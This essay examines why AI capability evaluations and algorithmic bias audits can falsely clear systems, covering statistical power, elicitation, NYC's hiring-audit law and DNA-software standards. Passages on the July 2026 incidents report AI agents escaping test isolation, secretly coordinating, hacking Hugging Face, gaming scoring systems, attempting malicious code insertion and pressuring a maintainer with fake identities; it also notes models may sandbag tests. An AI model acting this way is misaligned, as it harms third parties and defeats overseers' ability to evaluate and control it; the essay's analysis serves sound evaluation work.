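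Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This accurately describes what happened in the trial, but the main result does not rule out a 2.6-fold increase. If an increase of that size would be substantial, the result does not show that the models can't substantially help novices. Hong and colleagues acknowledged the trial's low power and warned against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The models are also well over a year old.

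Another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), shows how much the choice of task matters. Novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the 95% interval for the increase in their odds of being right ran from 2.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The whole interval is above 1, so this is a positive finding, but for work that needs no practical laboratory skill. The two studies are compatible, since AI could help a great deal with tasks on a computer and much less with laboratory work.

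### What would count as no difference

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two groups perform about equally well. They decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and claim equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. For a dangerous capability, they only need to rule out that the model increases attackers' success by more than the margin, because a decrease would not be a danger.

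The trial of 153 novices fails this test if the margin is a doubling, because its interval extends to 2.62, but passes if the margin is a tripling. If AI made no difference and about 6.6% of people finished either way, researchers would need, by a standard approximation, roughly 500 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling. The total would be more than six times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory. Easier tasks would reduce the number needed, because more people would finish, but they would be less like the dangerous work they stand in for.

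*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that studies of harmful AI assistance use equivalence tests instead of claiming "no significant difference". It also asks for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also favours reporting the size of an effect with an interval, but for new causal claims it lowers the usual significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%. This reduces false discoveries but makes real harm harder to detect. A study with 80% power at the 5% threshold has only about 50% power at 0.5%. If a developer used the stricter threshold and treated a non-significant result as reassuring, it could more easily report a finding of no danger.

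### Clearing a system of bias

Bias audits have the same problem with small numbers. A common measure in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The four-fifths rule, a long-standing US guideline, generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

Suppose an employer's software selects 30 of 100 men and 12 of 50 women. The rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio is exactly 0.80 and the software meets the guideline. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.4. In the long run, the software might select women at less than half the rate of men, or at a noticeably higher rate than men. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.73 and the software would have failed.

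With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.67 and 0.96. An auditor could then be confident that the software selects women less often than men, but still could not say whether the long-run ratio is above or below 0.80. Even if the software selected men and women at the same 30% rate, the employer would need around 1,800 applicants, a third of them women, to have a 90% chance of showing that the ratio is above 0.80.

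Small samples can also make fair software look biased. With 100 men and 50 women, and a true selection rate of 30% for both, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would fall below 0.80 by chance about one time in five. An auditor who compares the ratio with 0.80 and ignores its confidence interval will wrongly accuse some employers and clear others by mistake.

### Many groups and few people

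*Gender Shades* found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, which showed why auditors should look at combinations of characteristics. But the number of combinations grows quickly with each added characteristic. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three yes-or-no characteristics, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups. An audit of 10,000 people would have fewer than four in the average group. Even if software made no mistakes about four people in a group, the upper bound on its error rate for that group would be 53%.

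In 2018, Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's disparity by the group's share of the population and requiring the result to stay below a set limit. An auditor can check this condition with a reasonable amount of data, because it gives little weight to very small groups, whose error rates are the most uncertain. Himmelreich and colleagues object that it protects small groups least. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has essentially no protection, since even software that is always wrong about its members and always right about everyone else would pass.

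Software can also pass under this rule because the auditor has little data on a group. Suppose that software is right about 85% of all people but only 15% of one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.007, which is under the limit. If the auditor collects more data on the group until it makes up 20% of the total, the disparity rises to 0.14 and the software fails, although it treats the group no worse than before.

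Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of performance for every group, then choosing whether to presume the software fair or unfair. Suppose the software must be right about at least 70% of each group, and it is right about 75 of the 100 people sampled from one group. Allowing for chance, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 82%. The data don't settle whether it meets the minimum, so someone who presumes the software fair would accept it, and someone who presumes it unfair would reject it. If it were right about 300 of 400 people, both would accept it, because the whole plausible range would be above 70%.

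In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish flagging a group that a system treats badly from certifying that it treats a group acceptably. They set a stricter standard for certifying because they consider falsely calling a system fair more harmful than a false alarm. When they flag groups, they limit the expected share of wrong flags, for example to 10%. When they certify, they calculate a bound on the disparity for every group and require all the bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence. If they used a separate 95% bound for each of 58 unrelated groups, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 95%.

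To find bounds that hold for all groups at once, Cherian and Candès repeatedly resample the audit data and measure how far the groups' results move from the originals. They then make the margins wide enough to cover the largest deviation, adjusted for group size, in 95% of the samples, with wider margins for small groups. To flag disparities, they used ProPublica's COMPAS data on 6,781 people, divided into 58 groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups whose members were wrongly labelled high-risk at a rate at least five percentage points above average. An unflagged group may still have a disparity that large if the group is too small for the method to detect it. Many small groups will be neither flagged nor certified, and an auditor should report them as such instead of counting them as cleared.

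### Whether the trials resemble real use

All of these calculations assume that the people or requests in a test resemble those in actual use. This assumption fails more often than any other. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model answers 60% of a sample of questions correctly, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set. Likewise, a clean result gives an upper bound only for the kind of request the testers sampled.

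Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Most of the real messages were presumably innocent, so this doesn't show that the test requests are unlike real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test requests with, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing test sets.

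The people in a bias audit's sample may differ from the people the system judges. Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of politicians, and a product that worked equally well for all groups on those portraits could still do worse for some groups on dim or blurred pictures. A company may also show an auditor something other than what its users get. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) try to detect this form of manipulation in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

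Capability evaluations have a further difficulty, because attackers don't choose requests at random. Suppose a model always refuses 97% of the possible wordings of a dangerous request and always answers the other 3%. A tester who tries 20 randomly chosen wordings has about a 54% chance of seeing only refusals. But an attacker who finds one wording that works can succeed every time by reusing it, and can share it with others. Testing 30,000 random wordings would almost certainly reveal this weakness, because the wordings that work are among those the testers sample from. If the attacker uses a kind of method that the tests didn't include, 30,000 failed attempts provide no upper bound on how often it works.

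## How do capability evaluations miss dangers that are there?

Even a very large test can mislead if it tests the wrong thing. A developer that rules out a capability threshold reasons from "the model failed our tests" to "nobody can cause this harm with it". That step depends on five premises:

- The testers considered the right threats.
- Their proxy tasks track those threats.
- They got at least as much out of the model as a real user could.
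- The model was not holding back.
- Nothing that anyone adds later will change the result.

An evaluator who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true. If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but its failure on the tests no longer shows that it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists.

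GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, is a useful case for checking these premises. OpenAI explained how it had ruled out that Sol reached its highest threshold for hacking, and Sol then took part in two security incidents within the month. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

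OpenAI rated Sol High but not Critical. In the main test, Sol looked for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, with a great deal of computing power and a setup that could follow many lines of investigation at once for days. It found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of the program, but never produced a complete working attack.

### The right threats and the right tasks

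Testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that is also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that human experts miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the problem as a subtraction of sets:

untested capabilities = relevant capabilities \ assessed capabilities.

Nobody has a complete list of the relevant capabilities, so a tester cannot work out how many are left over.

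According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chemical and biological evaluations generally examine one AI tool at a time, although a real project might combine several, and it is unclear whether these evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

Evaluations can overestimate danger when they rely on written tasks, because someone who writes a good plan for producing a virus may not be able to carry it out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit, though it was too small to rule out a large one.

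A proxy task can also make a model look safer than it is, for example by requiring the model to do everything alone. OpenAI attributed Sol's failure to produce a complete attack mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. An experienced hacker may have that judgement, so Sol's failure is weak evidence of what such a person could do with its help.

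OpenAI made no mistake here, since the Critical threshold is about what a model can do without people. OpenAI treats Sol as High partly because it could help attackers, and adds safeguards for that reason. But a result below Critical does not show that the model would be no use in a serious attack on well-defended software.

### Better tools and more attempts

In the best-known failure of elicitation, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2. Buffer overflows are flaws that let a program write more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Google's Project Naptime then gave the model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, and its success rate rose to 71%. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the model exploited all of the flaws when it could also try several times.

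The original 5% was accurate for GPT-4 Turbo with the first set of tools, but it was a very bad estimate of what an attacker with better tools could achieve. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academics report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers elicited the result.

Examples from 2026 are less clear-cut because they seldom change the tools while keeping the model and tasks the same, but one shows the effect of repeated attempts. Irregular, a security company, tested Sol on 11 long hacking scenarios for OpenAI. Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts on average, but solved seven of the 11 scenarios (64%) at least once. The second figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying.

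Evaluators try to close this gap by testing models under generous conditions. In an August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) says the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That claim is too strong, because maximum effort may produce the best score in OpenAI's own setup, but GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from somebody else's setup. It is also not an upper bound in the statistical sense, which depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* was more careful in June, reporting that Sol did not produce a complete exploit for Chromium or Firefox "under the conditions tested" and acknowledging that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every use of a model or every combination with other tools.

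Evaluators have some advantages over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may have versions of a model without safety training, and can train it further on the dangerous task. Attackers can do this only if they have the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. So evaluators can probably outdo an amateur who uses a closed model through a website.

Evaluators are less likely to outdo a government with its own specialists, but such a government may not need the model unless it exceeds human ability or makes attacks possible on a much larger scale. If a developer publishes the model's weights, or somebody steals them, attackers can use the same methods as the evaluators, with no deadline.

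All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can, but a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Its low score can then look just like that of a model that lacks the ability.

### What changes after the test

A negative finding applies only to the version of a model that was tested, with the tools available at the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks after the model was announced in April 2026. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed both networks. It completed one of them, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The earlier failure on that network was out of date as evidence of safety in little more than a month.

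Because models improve, developers often test for precursors, easier abilities that they expect to see before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that both may appear together. The gap can close fast. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% by November. A developer that tested twice a year could have missed the whole change.

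### The July 2026 incidents

When OpenAI published Sol's system card on July 9, 2026, agents in its internal hacking evaluations had already begun to escape their isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents it meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

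METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Together, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. This is the closest recent counterpart to the GPT-4 Turbo case, because a new way of working got more out of existing models, but nobody measured the gain in a controlled comparison.

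The attack resembles part of OpenAI's definition of Critical. The agents discovered unknown flaws, combined them and took full control of a server, without being told by a human to attack Hugging Face. This does not establish that OpenAI was wrong about Sol, because an unreleased research model, similar in size to Sol, carried out most of the attack, and the system card does not cover that model. Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target, and whether a threshold for one model applies to hundreds of agents working together.

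OpenAI's August update again places Sol below Critical, on the grounds that the updated model's measured capabilities were similar to those of the July version. If the July assessment was wrong, this comparison would repeat the mistake. The public record therefore does not establish whether Sol was below Critical, but it shows that the evaluations had not covered the important threat of agents from separate tests working together.

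Even people who study such risks were surprised. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, explains that she had expected to find a few agents that escaped separately, and had assumed that they wanted the answers to their tasks. In fact, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the evaluation was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI had less reason to be surprised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May.

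The evaluation's scores would have been a poor guide to any of this. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted those answers. The agents could therefore have received credit for solving impossible tasks, with no sign in their scores of an attack on a real company.

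AISI had its own incident later that month, while testing models with open internet access and some safety filters turned off (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* names the models as Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

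Before this incident, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had described an earlier Mythos model as a step up from its predecessors, and OpenAI rated Sol as High. The incident therefore did not overturn a finding that the models lacked hacking ability. It was surprising because of what the models did with that ability. Evaluators need tests other than capability evaluations to learn what a model tends to do.

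Developers had run tests of that kind too. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model would act against people's intentions, as "very low". After the incidents, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. One of these problems was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic noted that earlier system cards had described both problems, so it had seen this tendency but may have given it too little weight. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a later Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1.

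Given these figures, "very low" seems an optimistic description of the model's behaviour. But a risk rating also depends on safeguards and on where people use the model. AISI had turned some of the safeguards off, and Anthropic warned that its simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. OpenAI similarly found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

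The incidents therefore show that the ratings were a poor guide to safety inside the testing environment, where evaluators remove safeguards to see what a model can do, but they do not prove that the ratings were wrong for the products people could buy.

### Why failing an easy test is good evidence

Defenders of capability evaluations have a strong reply to much of this. If a dangerous task requires everything an easier task does and more, a model that fails the easier task can't do the dangerous one. For example, a model that can't spot mistakes in written laboratory instructions is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus. The tester doesn't have to recreate the dangerous task, and slightly poor tools don't matter if the model fails by a wide margin.

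Suppose 99% of models with a dangerous capability would pass an easy test, but so would half of the models without it. As in the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models have the capability. Only two of those 200 fail, along with 400 of the other 800, so a model that fails has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes has a 33% chance, because 198 dangerous models pass along with 400 harmless ones. Easy tests are therefore informative mainly when models fail them, since failing cuts the probability from 20% to almost nothing, whereas passing raises it only to 33%.

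Elicitation still matters in this example. If poor tools made one in ten dangerous models fail, the chance that a failing model is dangerous would be 4.8%, almost ten times as high. A wide margin guards against this, because better tools would have to raise the score a lot to change the conclusion.

OpenAI used three tests to decide whether Sol had reached the Critical threshold for biology, and their margins are very different. The first two scores come from the August version and the last from the July version.

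| Test | Sol's score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | 5.3% | 30% |
| Designing DNA that outperforms a standard tool's designs | 12.6% | 90% |
| Predicting packaging by the shell of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.529 | 0.600 |

OpenAI goes by the majority of its three tests, so it did not repeat the last one in August after Sol had fallen short on the other two. Modest improvements in elicitation could close the narrow margin on that test. An improvement as large as GPT-4 Turbo's would also more than close the apparently comfortable margin on the protein test, though such a jump is less likely here because OpenAI had already given Sol a computer and a web browser. A developer that relies on a margin should state how much improvement from better elicitation it is allowing for.

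The reply also holds only if the dangerous task depends on the easier one. OpenAI describes the protein and DNA tests as possible proxies for some design abilities that could be used for harm. Sol might do badly at predicting which proteins bind and still help someone who has specialised software for that job, so its low score would not show that it was harmless.

The reply fits simulated networks better. AISI notes that its test networks are simpler and smaller than real company networks, so a model's success on one does not prove that it could attack a real company. For the same reason, failure on one is stronger evidence that it could not. Sol completed one of these networks in seven of ten attempts. It never completed another, which had more security, but it reached step 21 of 23 three times. Sol failed an easier version of the dangerous task on that second network, but it came too close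 for the failure to be reassuring for long.

### When models pass the easy tests

For some years, developers could rely on easy tests because models failed them. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, quotes Lawrence Chan of METR, who thought AI companies were implicitly using low scores to justify their releases. The article also reports that scores were rising fast. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions. Human experts with internet access scored about 79%.

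Passing a dangerous capability test does not settle whether a model is dangerous. If a model does well on a biology quiz, sceptics can reply that anyone could look up the facts. If it can also correct laboratory instructions, they can reply that a novice would not know what to ask or would lack the practical skill to follow the advice. Both objections are reasonable, and answering each one requires a harder and more expensive test. But a developer can keep setting harder tests until the model passes all of them, without ever deciding which result would be serious enough to act on.

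Buck Shlegeris, a researcher quoted by Transformer, predicted that within a year it would no longer be possible to argue that models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. For lower thresholds, he was largely right. OpenAI's older hacking challenges became too easy, so it selected 63 challenges that an earlier model had rarely solved, and Sol scored 96.7% on them. OpenAI now treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both hacking and biological and chemical risks, and relies on safeguards to prevent serious harm. Chan had expected this change from arguing that a model cannot do dangerous things to arguing that it cannot do them while people watch it closely.

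Arguments from inability are still used at the highest thresholds, but the tests there are no longer easy. Sol's main hacking test used real browsers and other real software, so it was close to the dangerous task. A model capable of the task could fail such a test because of bad luck, poor tools or too little time. If the test detected only 60% of capable models, a failure would leave a 9.5% chance that the model was dangerous, as in the earlier example, compared with 0.5% for the easy test.

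Barnett and Thiergart claim that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. They are right if establishing a limit means proving it, since, as they point out, nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has got the most out of a model. They also argue that a failure to elicit a capability is not by itself strong evidence that the model lacks it. This is too sweeping, because a model that has good tools and still fails by a wide margin at an easy step that a dangerous task requires very probably cannot do the dangerous task. They also accept that, for human misuse, only the capabilities that people can elicit matter. An evaluator of misuse can therefore aim for a limit on what a particular kind of attacker could achieve, without finding the model's full potential.

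Their argument is nevertheless stronger now than when they made it in 2024, because the models that most need testing now pass most of the easy tests. It is strongest for AI systems that act on their own, which Barnett and Thiergart warned might use capabilities that human evaluators had failed to discover. In July, OpenAI's agents turned a store of software packages into a message board and used it to organise an attack, which nobody had asked them to do. Evaluators cannot rule out this kind of danger by getting more out of a model than any user would, because no user is involved.

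## What happens when a bias audit clears a system?

Bias audits can also find no bias. Companies use these results, which can help them win customers, satisfy a law or persuade a judge. A result's legitimating weight is how much people rely on it to justify deploying a system or continuing to use it. Even a weak audit can produce a result with a lot of legitimating weight.

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look acceptable. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst an excuse for the harm it should have reduced. One of their examples is US privacy cases, which regulators often settle on condition that the company obtains an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled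 against several of its services during the same period. Such an assessment checks a company against its own goals, so the company can do well and still break the law.

A bias audit can mislead the public without anyone lying. The company usually chooses what the auditor examines and pays for the work. The auditor may measure only one narrow thing, and the public then takes "audited" to mean "fair". Sloane adds in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* that an audit can make technology based on pseudoscience look legitimate. Software that judged job applicants by the shape of their ears might select men and women at the same rate, and so pass an audit that compared only those rates.

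### Two audits of hiring software

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, partly from recorded video interviews. It hired the auditing firm ORCAA and announced in January 2021 that ORCAA had found the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Goodman and Trehu report that HireVue marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit, and that people could read the result only after signing a nondisclosure agreement.

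Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objected that ORCAA had looked at only one use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It had not examined the products that had drawn criticism, such as those that analysed applicants' faces. ORCAA may have been right about everything it examined, but its audit could not support a claim about HireVue's assessments in general.

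The second company, pymetrics, scored applicants on simple computer games. It let researchers from Northeastern University inspect its source code and data to see whether, as it claimed, it checked its scoring models against the four-fifths rule before clients used them. They concluded that it did. They did not test whether people who do well at the games are better at the job. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results and calls the audit independent, although pymetrics funded it and four of the paper's eight authors worked there.

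The pymetrics audit is much better public evidence than the HireVue one, because anyone can read what the researchers asked and how they answered it. In both cases, though, the company agreed to the question in advance and paid for the audit. This doesn't make either finding false, but an auditor who depends on companies for work has a reason to avoid questions those companies don't want asked. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect similar trouble under European and British laws on online platforms. They warn that traditional auditing firms could weaken ambitious audits through standard methods, subcontracting and tight deadlines.

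### New York's audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

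The auditor has to report each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Many tools only score applicants. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so strictly speaking nobody can pass or fail. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that news outlets nevertheless described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

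Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers claim an exemption because the software does not entirely replace human judgement (NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024)).

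### Few audits, mostly favourable

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

This does not show that the other employers broke the law. When a student found no audit, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have hidden the report. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

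Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

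A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to keep a bad audit result private, because the largest possible fine for a single continuing violation is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost much more. Suppose half of all tools have a low ratio, and employers publish 90% of good audits and 5% of bad ones. Then 95% of the published audits would be good, even if every auditor did honest and competent work. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad audits, but their results are what one would expect if employers had.

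Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 116 audits, published up to early November 2024, and found less favourable results. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios probably come from chance in small groups. Still, employers do publish unfavourable figures, so it would be wrong to treat the whole scheme as a way of hiding them.

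### What a good ratio can conceal

The law allows auditors to pool data across jobs and even employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish the ratio for all jobs combined from the ratio for each job. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
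| Job B | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 1.00 |

If software strongly favours men for one job and women for another, an audit that pools the results for both jobs can show perfect equality. An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers and contains little of its own. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

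Using the median has a similar weakness. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio for getting an interview, which is what matters to applicants, is 0.33.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. To see what difference this could make, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group could have. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *a*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, then

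*a* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*a* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 27% and the ratio to 0.53. If all 50 were women and the software selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

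Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits. Where the number of these applicants was available, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assumes that they all belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

The law permits audits to use invented test data when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will make groups look roughly equal even if the software is biased, so such an audit provides no evidence about whether the software is fair.

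Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

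Much of this is legal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

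The department had also received only two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence that applicants had little to complain about, because many would not have known that software had screened them. Those who did know might not have got through, since only three of the Comptroller's 12 test calls to the city's helpline reached the right place.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and initiating more checks itself. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

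### Complying without achieving the purpose

Goodman and Trehu want clear standards for audits, which would give auditors less room to choose an easy question. But a standard can fail too. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for testing probabilistic genotyping software, which crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. The software estimates how much better the DNA evidence fits one explanation, such as that a suspect contributed to the sample, than another. Audits of this software test accuracy rather than bias, but they too can clear it for use on people who had no say in its use.

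The standard, ASB 018, requires each laboratory to test the software before using it on real cases. The tests are meant to find the limits within which the software is reliable. For example, a laboratory might find that results become too unreliable when a sample mixes five people's DNA.

Jin and colleagues examined five audit reports from four laboratories and concluded that all five could count as compliant. None of the reports used the software's errors to set limits on the kinds of sample it could handle. One laboratory found that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests and wrongly included other people in up to 1.3%, and reported that the software had performed "as expected".

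Some of the tests were also easier than real casework. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample. In one New York test, the analysts' estimate was too low for 25 of 40 samples with five contributors, which led to some wrong results. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case.

ASB 018 allows all this because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but not to decide beforehand what would count as a failure. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2. In a criminal trial the consequences can be serious, because a judge may treat compliance with the standard as a reason to trust the evidence. The court in *U.S. v. Anderson* did so when it decided whether to admit results from such software. Courts have also excluded results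 from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, but they can do this only if the laboratory has set a range.

Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could. Only one of the five reports claims to comply with it, and three predate it. The study therefore shows what the standard would allow, not how laboratories generally behave under it.

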